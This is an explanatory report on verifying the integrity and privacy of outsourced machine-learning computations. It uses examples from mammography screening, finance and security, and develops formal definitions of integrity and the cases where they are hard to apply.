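# Integrity and privacy of outsourced machine learning in medicine, finance and security

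## What outsourcing a machine-learning computation involves

An organisation outsources a machine-learning computation when it sends data to a model on somebody else's computers and acts on the answer. Hospitals do this with medical images and banks with loan applications. It spares them the cost of building models and buying hardware, but they cannot see what the remote computers did with the data or who read it along the way. Computer scientists treat the first as a question of integrity (whether the answer came from the agreed computation) and the second as a question of privacy (what anyone else learned).

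The example used throughout is a hospital that sends a screening mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, to a company whose model runs on a rented cloud machine. A few minutes later the company returns a number, the patient's risk of breast cancer over the next five years. This example combines features of two real tools. The US medical-device regulator, the FDA (2025), has authorised a tool from the company Clairity that computes this risk as a percentage from a mammogram. A Boston hospital has since used it to give its first clinical score, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie's report *First Clairity Breast cancer risk score given at BIDMC*. The route through the cloud comes from an older and simpler tool, CureMetrix's cmTriage, which only flags suspicious mammograms. The summary that the FDA (2019) published when it cleared cmTriage describes that route step by step.

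### Model, weights and commitment

In this setting, a model is a function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights, and can be written as score = f(image, weights). The architecture f specifies the order of the multiplications and additions that use these weights. To find the weights during training, the developer collects mammograms of women whose later history it knows, measures how far the model's scores are from what happened, and adjusts the weights to make the total error over all the examples as small as it can. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) define training in essentially this way in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*. During inference, which follows training, the weights stay fixed and the model computes a score for a new image.

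A hospital that wants to hold a company to an agreed model needs a way to identify that model, even if the company refuses to hand over the weights. The company can provide this with a commitment. It runs the file of weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that gives the same one. The string doesn't reveal the weights, because there are billions of them, too many for anyone to guess and check against the string. For something easy to guess, such as a yes-or-no diagnosis, the company would first mix in a secret random number. The commitment identifies the agreed model, but it doesn't show that the company used that model on a given image or that the model is any good.

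A provider may need to commit to more than the model's weights. cmTriage, for example, marks an exam as suspicious when its score exceeds an adjustable threshold. In CureMetrix's figures, adjusted to a population in which 0.5% of exams show cancer, one setting catches 84.4% of cancers and flags 6.4% of all exams, while the default setting catches 93% and flags 24%. Both settings would use the same weights. Language models have more such settings, and the scheme in *FlashProve-Next* (2026) commits the provider to the weights, number formats, hidden instructions and the rule for choosing each word.

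### The parties, and the path of one request

The hospital is the client, since it sends the data and acts on the result. The patient is the data subject, the person the data is about, and usually has no contract with anyone beyond the hospital. The provider is the company that sells the score. It may also be the model owner, which holds the rights to the weights, but these can be different companies. AuntMinnie's *iCAD, Google eye independent reader role for mammo AI* reports a deal to build Google's mammography model into iCAD's products. The operator physically runs the computers. DeepHealth, a large seller of imaging AI, has built its platform entirely on Google Cloud, so a hospital that buys from DeepHealth also relies on Google's computers. The hospital may also buy through a reseller. Imaging Technology News (2026) describes how GE HealthCare, which makes mammography machines, distributes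 DeepHealth's cloud-based breast software.

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on models sold as services, notes that a reseller can claim its model comes from a certain upstream company, and that the customer cannot verify the claim without some additional mechanism.

The mammography machine stores the image in the hospital's picture archive. Software inside the hospital makes a copy, removes the patient's identifying details, encrypts the copy, sends it off and then deletes it. Up to this point the hospital is in control, and anyone listening on the network sees only encrypted data, its size and the time it was sent.

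The provider's software then decrypts the image, as it normally must to run the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that a neural network's arithmetic needs direct access to the values of the inputs and weights, and describes methods of computing on encrypted values as too immature for AI inference at the necessary scale. The readable image sits in the ordinary memory of a server, whose central processor prepares it and passes it to a graphics processor, a chip that performs many multiplications at once. The graphics processor, which already holds the weights, computes the result and returns it to the server for encryption. Software at the hospital then attaches the result to the right patient and updates the radiologist's worklist. In CureMetrix's tests, the processing took 3.35 minutes on average.

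The provider's engineers control the software, so they can read the image, the weights and the score, and can write any of them to a log. The operator controls the machine that the software runs on. In an ordinary deployment, the company that supplies the infrastructure can read anything in the server's memory, according to *Security Model*, Cohere's documentation for a service designed to prevent such access. Moving the computation to the graphics processor does not clear the server's memory. In an experiment with a language model, *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) recovered nine tagged traces of a prompt from main memory immediately after the graphics processor had finished its share of the computation, and the same nine after ten idle seconds. The experiment used consumer software with only part of the model on the graphics processor. A medical server may retain less, but the image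 still has to pass through its main memory.

The provider also has reason to worry about the operator. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that a provider on rented machines keeps control of the software but gives up physical control of the servers and the wiring between chips. A patient's image passes through quickly, but the model's weights stay loaded while the machine answers what may be millions of requests, so a thief with access to the hardware has plenty of time to steal them.

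The hospital sees almost nothing of this. What it gets from cmTriage is the word "Suspicious" or a blank.

### Who holds the secret

The mammogram example shows only one way to divide ownership of the data, model and machines. Four arrangements cover most cases. They differ in who has information to keep private and whether the client could compute the correct answer itself.

| Arrangement | The weights | The client's data | Can the client recompute an answer? |
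|---|---|---|---|
| The client's own model on rented machines | The client's secret, exposed to the operator | Secret, exposed to the operator | Yes, if it keeps a machine that can run the model |
| The provider's secret model behind an interface | The model owner's secret, kept from the client | Secret, exposed to the provider and the operator | No |
| A public model hosted by a third party | No secret | Secret, exposed to the host | Yes, with enough hardware |
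| Training by a contractor | The client's, but the contractor has seen them | A whole training set, exposed to the contractor | Only by repeating the training |

A hospital that runs its own model on a rented machine can check the results by sending test images and comparing the scores with its own, but the host can defeat this check if it recognises the tests. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026) studies a model owner in this position and assumes that the host inspects incoming queries, chooses the replies, and may have kept the original model. Such a host could use the original model for the test images and something else for the patients' images.

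When a provider keeps its model secret behind an interface, it needs the hospital's private image to run the model, and the hospital would need the provider's secret weights to rerun it and check the result. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) observes that the secrecy of commercial models such as GPT and Gemini also means that clients must use the provider's cloud for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a client's own data. Public weights remove this obstacle for anyone who can afford to run the model, but many businesses rent hosting because they would rather not run it themselves.

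A training contractor receives thousands of patients' records and returns a file of weights, which the client has to trust came from the agreed procedure. Training and inference need separate checks, because, as *Trusting What You Cannot See* notes, a provider that fine-tunes faithfully may still misbehave during inference, and one that misbehaves during fine-tuning may still run inference faithfully.

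### Four ways a provider can fail

An outsourced computation can go wrong by accident. Somebody might load last year's weights, or an update might change how the software scales images before the model receives them. The error may go unnoticed because a score from the wrong weights is still a number between 0 and 100.

A provider may also change the computation deliberately to save money. *FlashProve-Next* lists ways to do this without the customer noticing: using a smaller model when demand is high, storing weights at lower precision, skipping layers, or reusing a stored answer to a similar earlier request. The list concerns language models, but a smaller or lower-precision network would also make mammograms cheaper to analyze. Such a provider wants to spend less per image, not to harm patients or read their records. It will avoid any shortcut that would lose it more money in contracts than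 it saves in electricity.

A curious employee lets the computation run correctly but looks at the images, while a malicious one might alter scores or sell the data. Cryptographers treat these cases separately because it is much easier to defend against a party that follows the rules and only reads what it can.

Finally, an outsider may break into the provider or the operator. The provider's honesty does not protect the hospital in this case, because the intruder has whatever access the provider's software had.

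A defence against one of these problems may not protect against the others. Heavy contract penalties may deter a provider from cutting costs, but they won't deter an intruder. Running every image twice on the same system catches random hardware faults but not incorrect weights, which produce the same wrong score both times. Cryptographic defences can also be partial. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018), a paper on using protected hardware for neural networks, compares two earlier systems. SafetyNets lets the client check the result but reveals the client's data to the server, while Gazelle hides the data but gives the client no way to check the result. A hospital that bought Gazelle to stop curious employees from reading its data would have no protection against a cheap substitute model, and with SafetyNets the employees could still read the data. Even a perfect proof that the committed model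 produced the score would not rule out an intruder having copied the image beforehand.

### Security-critical and sensitive uses

A use of machine learning is *security-critical* if a wrong output does serious harm, and *sensitive* if disclosing the data does serious harm.

A computation can be security-critical without being sensitive, and vice versa. A model that reads public river gauges and warns downstream towns of floods is security-critical because a missed warning can drown people, but it is not sensitive because its inputs are already on the web. When a patient dictates a private diary to a speech-to-text service, the computation is sensitive because publication of the diary could ruin her, though a misheard word would only be a nuisance.

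The mammogram clearly needs privacy, and it needs integrity too, because a wrong score can cause harm. In its 2025 order on Clairity's tool, the FDA says that a falsely high score can lead to unnecessary imaging or preventive measures, and that a falsely low one can mean a woman goes without imaging or prevention she should have had. How critical integrity is depends on what people do with the output. cmTriage only affects the order in which a radiologist looks at exams, and she reads all of them anyway, so a wrong flag will often only delay a reading. An error in a five-year risk is harder to catch. A radiologist who disagrees with a flag can look at the image again, but she can't tell by eye that a risk of 3.1% should have been 1.4%.

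### From time-sharing to cloud models

The problem is older than the cloud, and for a long time researchers worked on integrity and privacy separately. Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos (1978), in *On Data Banks and Privacy Homomorphisms*, imagined a small loan company that keeps its records on a commercial time-sharing computer, which many customers rent at once. The company wants to know its average outstanding loan without letting the machine's systems programmers read its records. It has four options, all still open to a hospital today. It could buy its own computer, use the rented one only for storage and decrypt everything at the office, persuade the time-sharing company to modify the hardware so that readable data exists only briefly inside the processor, or find a form of encryption that lets the computer work on the data without decrypting it.

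The paper also found a limit on the last one. If the computer can encrypt numbers it chooses and tell which of two encrypted numbers is larger, it can find out the size of any loan by comparing it with known amounts and narrowing the range. The paper addressed only secrecy, so a loan company that used such encryption would have no way to tell whether the average it got back was right.

Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991) gave the integrity half of the problem its classic image in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, that of a single reliable PC monitoring a herd of supercomputers that run unreliable software on untested hardware. They proved that a checker can do this in time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the computation's length. They note that even the number of particles in the visible universe has a logarithm under 300. The supercomputers have to do somewhat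 more work, because they must rewrite the record of the computation in a redundant form in which an error anywhere shows up almost everywhere, so the checker needs to read only a few places at random. They aimed for reliability and did not try to hide the data from the supercomputers.

In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum described a server that runs a computation for a weaker client and proves the result through an exchange of messages. The server's work is feasible for a real machine, and the client checks the proof in time roughly proportional to the size of its input. By then companies were beginning to rent computing on a large scale. Walfish and Blumberg later surveyed attempts to turn the theory into working systems in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them* and judged them close to practical.

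Tramèr and Boneh addressed both integrity and privacy for neural networks in 2018. They wrote that as machine learning enters "security-critical or sensitive domains", there is a growing need for these properties when a client outsources the computation. They require a scheme to provide one or more of them, depending on the application. By that standard, the flood model needs integrity, the dictated diary needs privacy, and the mammogram needs both.

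## Why medicine, finance and security use machine learning run by others

Hospitals, banks and security agencies get much of their machine learning from outside suppliers. Surveys mostly record who supplied a model, which can differ from whose computers run it. A hospital can run a purchased model on its own server, and a bank can rent machines from Amazon to run a model its staff wrote.

### Medicine

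Most FDA-authorised AI devices analyse images. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after the update of 4 September 2026, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. At the end of 2025 it had 1,451, of which 1,104 (76%) were in radiology. A study of the full list to that date, described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, found few devices in many specialties that treat large numbers of patients.

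The list is a rough measure. According to the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, the agency identifies devices by AI-related terms in the public summaries of its decisions, and adds devices with late summaries in a later update. The list also counts products, so it doesn't show how many hospitals, if any, use each device.

The best evidence that such software helps patients comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that compared this practice with AI-supported reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to the usual double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.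 The AI sorted exams for reading by one radiologist or two and helped the radiologists spot cancers. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, identifies the software as version 1.7.0 of ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara.

The trial mainly compared rates of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The 12% difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI was not worse than double reading by more than a margin fixed in advance. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without, according to the medical reference service epocrates. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear.

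The interval rates correspond to about 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the group without AI. These women made up 19.5% and 26.2% of all the cancers in their groups, so screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. That agrees with the 29% rise in detection that ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) cites from an earlier analysis. Screening with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the additional cancers probably grew too slowly to cause symptoms before the next screening, and a few might never have harmed anyone, so the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% in the share of cancers found at screening may overstate the benefit to patients. However, Hall reports that invasive interval cancers, which matter most, were 16% fewer in the AI group.

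Hospitals also want to save labour. ICT&health reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading work, and ecancer reports that the researchers think a shortage of staff strengthens the case for AI in screening. But this saving makes the software's output more critical, because a low score in the Swedish scheme removes the second reader, whereas the simpler tool cmTriage only changes the order of a radiologist's queue. If a provider secretly ran a worse model, some women with cancer would get one reading when they should have had two. The trial's results are for version 1.7.0, so a hospital that relies on them needs to know whether that version is processing its images.

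Hospitals also apply machine learning to patients' records. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI connected to their electronic records, up from 66% the year before. About nine in ten of these hospitals used it to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness. Use for billing and scheduling grew fastest, by 25 and 16 percentage points. ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology office, also found that 80% of hospitals used models from the company that sells their records software, 52% used models from another company, and 50% used models they had developed themselves. Many hospitals used more than one source.

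Whether a hospital uses predictive AI seems to depend heavily on its records software. Among hospitals with the market-leading vendor, 90% used predictive AI, compared with 50% of other hospitals, according to TechTarget's *Hospital adoption of EHR integrated predictive AI spikes*. This gap doesn't prove that the choice of vendor increases AI use, because larger hospitals may be more likely both to buy from that vendor and to use AI. But a hospital whose records software includes a model doesn't have to select, connect or maintain one itself.

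Language models reach many hospitals in the same way. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* describes a 2024 survey of 2,174 hospitals in which 31.5% had generative AI built into their records system and another 24.7% planned to have it within a year. One common kind of product listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, so its provider receives a recording of everything the patient says. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two such products or to neither. Nabla's product cut the time spent on each note by about a tenth relative to the control group, while Microsoft's made no significant difference.

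A doctor reads the draft before signing it and can correct an invented symptom if she notices it, but she can do nothing about a leaked recording. A leak at a supplier can affect millions of people. In 2024, criminals broke into Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims for US hospitals and doctors, and took data on about 190 million people. Hospitals had sent the company patients' data for the same reason they send data to AI providers, which is that they didn't want to do the work themselves.

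### Finance

Lenders use machine learning to estimate whether a borrower will repay. Banks and card companies use it to decide whether a payment is fraudulent while the customer waits, and to flag transfers that may be money laundering for staff to investigate. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) describes European Central Bank research that lists credit scoring and fraud detection among the growing uses.

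The benefits claimed for machine learning in finance are large, but the evidence for them is weaker than the Swedish trial's. The figures below all come from organisations that built, used or sold the systems, and none comes from a randomised trial. In 2019, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published results from Upstart, a company that scores borrowers for banks. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one, at average interest rates 16% lower. The US Treasury credited machine learning with recovering $1 billion in cheque fraud in the 2024 fiscal year. Google Cloud announced in 2023 that its anti-money-laundering system had found two to four times as much confirmed suspicious activity at the bank HSBC while producing over 60% fewer alerts.

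The best figures on adoption come from the UK. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is its fourth survey on the subject with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The regulators warn against comparing the years too closely because the respondents and the survey's scope changed.

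Outside suppliers provided 17% of UK financial firms' AI systems in 2022, 33% in 2024 and 39% in 2026, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). Among the systems that firms consider most important to their business, the share rose from 35% in 2024 to 53% in 2026. However, firms put only 7% of their systems in this category in 2026, down from 16% in 2024, so high-importance systems from outside suppliers fell from about 5.6% of all systems to 3.7%. Their number may still have grown, because firms reported more high-importance systems than before. Almost half of the firms reported ten or fewer AI systems of any kind, while ten firms accounted for 43% of the total.

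Wraight reports that 77% of respondents had deep knowledge of the systems they built themselves, but only 24% had deep knowledge of the systems they bought. For bought systems, 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. Managing the risks of vendors' models was the most common difficulty in governing AI, named by 54%. According to DIGIT, almost all the firms that completed the full questionnaire had a firmwide AI policy, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring. So a British bank that uses a supplier's model will usually have written assurance that the model behaves as described, but often no routine of its own for checking this.

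Many firms depend on the same few suppliers. DIGIT reports that the three largest accounted for 79% of the British firms' relationships with cloud and computing companies. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that the top three cloud companies served more than 80% of the industry worldwide. Of the firms in that survey, 76% used OpenAI's models and 57% used Google's.

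The Financial Stability Board (FSB) monitors risks to the financial system for the G20 countries. Its 2025 report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, divides the supply of generative AI into specialised chips, cloud computing, training data, large pre-trained models, and the applications that people use. The market for chips is the most concentrated. A bank that buys an application may have a contract only with its seller, but the application also depends on the companies that supply the model and the cloud computing, and a failure at either would stop it. Some technology companies now sell several of these layers together, which makes their products faster and easier to install but harder to leave.

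How much this matters depends on what banks use the systems for and how quickly they could switch. In 2025 the FSB thought financial firms still made little use of generative AI in critical operations. It also found little evidence that authorities were studying in depth whether firms could switch AI suppliers. By August 2026 its chair, Andrew Bailey, was asking firms and technology companies to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", as Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. The FSB followed in October with twelve voluntary practices for adopting AI, listed in DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The last is for firms to manage their dependence on outside providers.

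The FSB worries mostly about suppliers that stop working, but a supplier that keeps working and returns wrong answers can be harder to spot. In 2022 a coding error led the credit bureau Equifax to send lenders incorrect credit scores for about three weeks, which the lenders could hardly have noticed. Equifax said that the scores of fewer than 300,000 people had shifted by 25 points or more, enough in some cases to affect whether they got a loan or what they paid for it. In 2017, intruders stole Equifax's records on about 147 million people, most of whom had never chosen to do business with the company, though their lenders had.

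### Security

Security covers some very different uses, from antivirus software on an office computer to the analysis of satellite images for an army.

Malware detection is the most widespread of these uses. *Detonating a bad rabbit*, Microsoft's account of a 2017 attack, explains how the company divides the work between the customer's computer and its own. A user in St Petersburg downloaded a file disguised as a software update. The antivirus program on the computer flagged the file as suspicious but could not determine whether it was malware, so it sent a description to Microsoft's cloud. Models there estimated the probability of malware at 81.6%, below the 90% needed to block a file automatically. The cloud service then requested the file, ran it in an isolated environment and analysed it with larger models, which raised the estimate above the threshold. Fourteen minutes after the first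 report, Microsoft was blocking the file for its other customers.

The customers benefited from a report by a stranger's computer, and could not have done so if each had used a separate model. In return, each customer lets a supplier collect suspicious files, which can include confidential documents.

Intrusion detection looks for signs of an attack in records of computer and network activity. So few of these records come from attacks that even a small rate of false alarms can make a detector useless. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* gives the example of a system that produces a million records a day, 20 of them from attacks. A detector that catches all 20, and raises a false alarm on one innocent record in 100,000, gives 30 alarms a day, a third of them false. If the false-alarm rate is one in 1,000, it gives about 1,020 alarms, and only 2% of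 them are real. A provider that switched to a slightly worse model to save money could therefore overwhelm the security staff with false alarms, or raise the threshold to avoid this and miss attacks.

Suppliers of security software need deep access to their customers' machines, so their mistakes can do serious damage. In July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file of detection settings that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. The fault was in ordinary code, not a machine-learning model, but the file went out through the usual channel for detection updates.

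London's Metropolitan Police uses face recognition software from the Japanese company NEC to compare the faces of people filmed in the street with a watchlist of people it is looking for. The force runs the software on its own equipment in vans, so NEC provides the model but doesn't receive the faces. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the system in 2023. At one setting it recognised 89% of the people on the watchlist who walked past, and it wrongly matched about one passer-by in 6,000 when the list had 10,000 faces. The force has since used a stricter setting. In its 2025 annual report, it counted 962 arrests and ten false alerts in a year among more than three million faces, but nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past without an alert.

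An officer is supposed to compare the faces before stopping anyone, which should catch most false matches, but this kind of check can fail. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after a face-recognition search returned him as a possible match for a blurred image from a shop camera. He spent about 30 hours in custody.

At US airports the border agency, Customs and Border Protection, photographs each departing passenger and sends the image to a cloud service, which compares it with passport and visa photographs of the people booked on the flight. NEC supplies the matching algorithm here too. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2020 that the system met its accuracy targets, but that airlines captured only about 80% of passengers against a target of 97%. Theft of facial images is a lasting privacy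 risk because travellers cannot replace their faces as they can a passport. In 2019 hackers stole about 184,000 images of travellers from a subcontractor, Perceptics, which had copied them to its own network without the agency's permission.

For military analysis, the best-documented system is the US Department of Defense's Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies with technology from Amazon, Microsoft and others. It combines satellite images, drone video and other data, and marks possible targets. This lets fewer people work faster. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a US Army unit with about 20 people on targeting matched the output of a cell that had needed some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But according to a 2024 Bloomberg report by Katrina Manson, Maven could correctly identify a tank only about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow, while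 soldiers in the unit could do so 84% of the time. The field has changed a lot since those figures were reported, but the Pentagon has published little to replace them.

Striking a wrong target can kill civilians, and tired analysts who have to confirm hundreds of suggested targets a day may miss the error. Secrecy matters just as much, for the queries as well as the images, because someone who learns which valley an army has been asking about can guess where it plans to go.

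### Why the computation leaves the building

Hardware is the most obvious reason. DeepSeek's R1, which the FSB gives as an example of a cheaper model with public weights, has 671 billion weights. Stored at one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common graphics processor for AI, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a hospital would need nine of them, at tens of thousands of dollars each, just to hold the model.

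A mammography model is far smaller and may fit on one graphics processor, but sharing the machine still saves money. At the 3.35 minutes per exam that CureMetrix measured, a hospital that takes 60 screening mammograms a day would use a machine for less than three and a half hours, about a seventh of the day. A provider can share the machine among several hospitals so that none of them has to pay for the idle hours.

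Clients who want the most capable models usually have to use ones run by others, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights secret and sell only access. The FSB notes that many financial firms can realistically use only outside generative models, because they could not afford to develop their own or hire the people to do it. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of financial firms had built internal systems on someone else's foundation model, a large general-purpose model trained once for many uses.

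Skilled staff are scarce even for smaller tasks. Somebody has to connect a model to the records system, notice when its accuracy drops and fix it, even at night. Rural hospitals usually cannot employ such people, though a large teaching hospital may. Small, rural and independent hospitals in the US are behind in using predictive AI, and those that catch up will probably do so with a supplier's help.

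The last reason is that the supplier keeps the model up to date. Customers want frequent updates to a malware model, because one that is a month old can miss malware that has appeared since. Updates are less clearly welcome in medicine. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) points out that AI devices can change over time and might then perform differently from how they did in testing before their approval. A supplier that runs the model centrally can repair a fault for every hospital in an afternoon, but it can introduce a fault just as easily.

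### Models that stay in house

Some organisations have moved away from outsourced machine learning, or never used it. Models with public weights make this easier. The FSB notes that a firm can download one and run it on its own machines, and that small language models need much less computing power than large ones. Security agencies have gone furthest in isolating their models. In 2024 Microsoft installed OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies in a cloud with no connection to the internet. Since 2025 Google has offered its Gemini models on hardware that a customer can keep in its own building. In both cases the client still can't inspect the weights, but its questions no longer travel to the provider's ordinary data centres.

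In finance, regulators are the most likely to avoid machine learning run by others. The Cambridge survey found that 46% of them used no cloud infrastructure and 24% used no foundation models.

In-house development remains common in hospitals and among the organisations that these regulators oversee. Half of US hospitals with predictive AI use models they developed themselves. British financial firms built 61% of their AI systems, down from 67% in 2024 and 83% in 2022. These figures do not measure how many models run on their owners' hardware, since a bank that writes its own fraud model and runs it on a rented machine still counts as a developer. The share of computation done on firms' own hardware must be smaller than 61%, unless many firms install bought models on their own servers.

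The technology trade body techUK, whose members include suppliers of cloud computing and AI, argued in November 2026 that British finance can be sovereign without owning its technology, provided that it keeps control and a choice of suppliers. But the concentration in cloud computing limits choice, and the small share of firms that understand the systems they buy weakens control. In-house computation would remove some of the need for verification, but many of the organisations with most at stake are now buying more from outside.

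### Where integrity or privacy matters more

Medicine, finance and security all need both integrity and privacy, but which is more urgent depends on the use and can differ within a single field. Integrity matters more where a wrong output takes effect before anyone could realistically notice it. Privacy matters more where a person checks the output anyway and a leak of the data would do lasting harm. Both are urgent in military analysis, where either a mistake or a leak can lead to deaths.

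| Field | Integrity matters more | Privacy matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Cancer risk scores, and screening in which a low score removes the second reader. A wrong number looks normal, and the patient may go without care. | Notes drafted from recorded consultations. The doctor can correct the draft but cannot recall a leaked recording. |
| Finance | Credit scores and the blocking of payments. The decision is often automatic, and the customer sees only the result. | Money-laundering checks. Staff investigate the alerts, but the data covers all customers' payments, and a leak could warn a suspect. |
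| Security | Malware and intrusion detection. The software acts within seconds, and a missed attack leaves no alert to review. | Face recognition with an officer's check. The officer can reject a false match, but nobody can replace a stolen face. |
| Security: military analysis | Target identification, where a mistake can kill civilians. | The images and the questions asked about them, which can reveal an army's plans. |

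## Integrity: whether the agreed computation was run

A scheme for outsourcing the hospital's mammogram scoring has integrity if the hospital's checks are very likely to catch a wrong score.

### The definition

Tramèr and Boneh make this exact with a property they call *t-integrity*. A scheme has it if, for every model F, every input x and every server S*,

Pr[ỹ ∉ {F(x), ⊥}] < t

F is the agreed model with its weights fixed, so F(x) is the correct score for the image x. S* is the server that answers, and the star means that it may depart from the agreed procedure in any computationally feasible way. ỹ is what the hospital's software outputs after running its checks, and it equals ⊥ if the software rejected the answer. In words, the chance that the hospital accepts anything other than the correct score is below t.

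The chance comes from random choices made during the check, such as which part of the computation to examine, and not from the choice of patient. The limit has to hold for every image separately, so a provider can't meet it by scoring 999 images honestly and inventing the thousandth score. If the limit t is one in a million and the hospital sends 15,000 exams a year, it should accept a wrong score less than once in 60 years on average, even if the provider cheats on every exam.

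Tramèr and Boneh also require correctness, which means that the hospital gets F(x) whenever the server is honest. Integrity alone would allow software that rejected every answer, which would be useless. A dishonest server can still refuse to give an acceptable answer, but the hospital will notice.

The formal definition assumes that both sides know F. If the provider keeps its model secret, it first has to commit to that model, for example by publishing a hash of the weights. Otherwise it could pick the model after seeing the image, and any number would be the correct output of some model.

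### Accuracy, robustness and fairness

Integrity requires only that the provider run the agreed computation F, however good or bad F is. A provider that faithfully runs a model that misses half of all cancers still meets this requirement. Accuracy is how often the model's answers agree with the patients' true condition. Robustness is whether an answer stays the same when the image changes in ways that shouldn't matter, such as a little noise from the scanner. Fairness, in one common sense, is whether the model makes mistakes equally often for different groups of patients. A hospital can study all three before it signs a contract, using images of patients whose outcomes it knows. But if the provider then switches to another model, the hospital can't rely on those results for later patients.

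A provider that quietly installs a more accurate model breaches integrity too. A hospital that had chosen its alarm threshold to suit the old model's scores would then flag a different share of its patients, though most hospitals might welcome the new model. Integrity does not protect against a backdoor, a hidden flaw that somebody trained into the model before the provider committed to it.

### Hard cases

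Suppose a provider uses quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision) without telling anyone, and a triage tool still prints "Suspicious" for the same exam. The definition concerns only outputs, so there is no breach on that exam, even if the underlying score has moved from 0.71 to 0.70. If the product returns the score itself, there is a breach. Sooner or later, the tool will also process an exam whose score is close enough to the threshold for quantisation to change the printed word. Quantisation is not dishonest in itself, because the parties can agree that F is the quantised model. Tramèr and Boneh's own system, Slalom, rounds weights and inputs to the nearest 1/256, which reduced accuracy by less than 0.5% on the models they tested.

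Two runs of the same model on the same input can also give different results, even when both are done honestly. Computers keep a fixed number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor splits long sums among many small units, and the order in which it combines them can depend on the chip, the software and the number of other requests it is handling. One run may return 3.1002% and another 3.1001%, and under the strict definition at least one of them is wrong.

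Slalom avoids the problem by converting all the numbers to integers, for which the order of addition makes no difference. A simpler remedy is to accept any score within a small margin of the correct one, but this also lets a cheat alter the score by that much. Such a small change hardly matters for a risk percentage, but it matters more for a language model, which writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

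Language models also usually pick tokens partly at random, so F(x) is a single answer only if the parties agree on the random numbers as well. Otherwise, F gives many possible answers, each with some probability, and a client has to collect several answers and check whether together they are consistent with those probabilities.

Suppose a provider runs the right weights but adds a hidden line to every request, telling the model to keep its answers short. If F is just the weights, the provider has run F on an input the client never sent. If F includes the provider's standing instructions, a line that both sides know about is part of the agreed computation, and only a change to it is a breach. *The name is not the model* argues for the wider definition, which would also cover any safety filters and the computers that handle the request. It describes a service in which a component outside the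 weights decided the safety outcome, so a hash of the weights would not have covered it. The evidence comes from one service and a sample of 100, which is enough to show that this can happen but not how often.

A silent hardware error is an easier case. S* can be any server, including an honest company's server with a faulty chip, so integrity fails whenever the hospital accepts a wrong score, whatever the cause. A scheme with t-integrity therefore has to catch hardware faults too, although the cause still matters for the contract and any lawsuit.

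Finally, a reseller may pass on a request faithfully and receive the correct answer, F(x), but reword it before sending it to the client. Some rewriting is legitimate, such as removing names. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes that the upstream company sign each request together with its answer, and that every intermediary sign a receipt linking the answer it received to the one it passed on. The client could then see who had rewritten the answer. The signatures wouldn't show whether the rewriting was reasonable, which weights the upstream company had used, or whether that company had added hidden instructions.

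### Waiting for the outcomes

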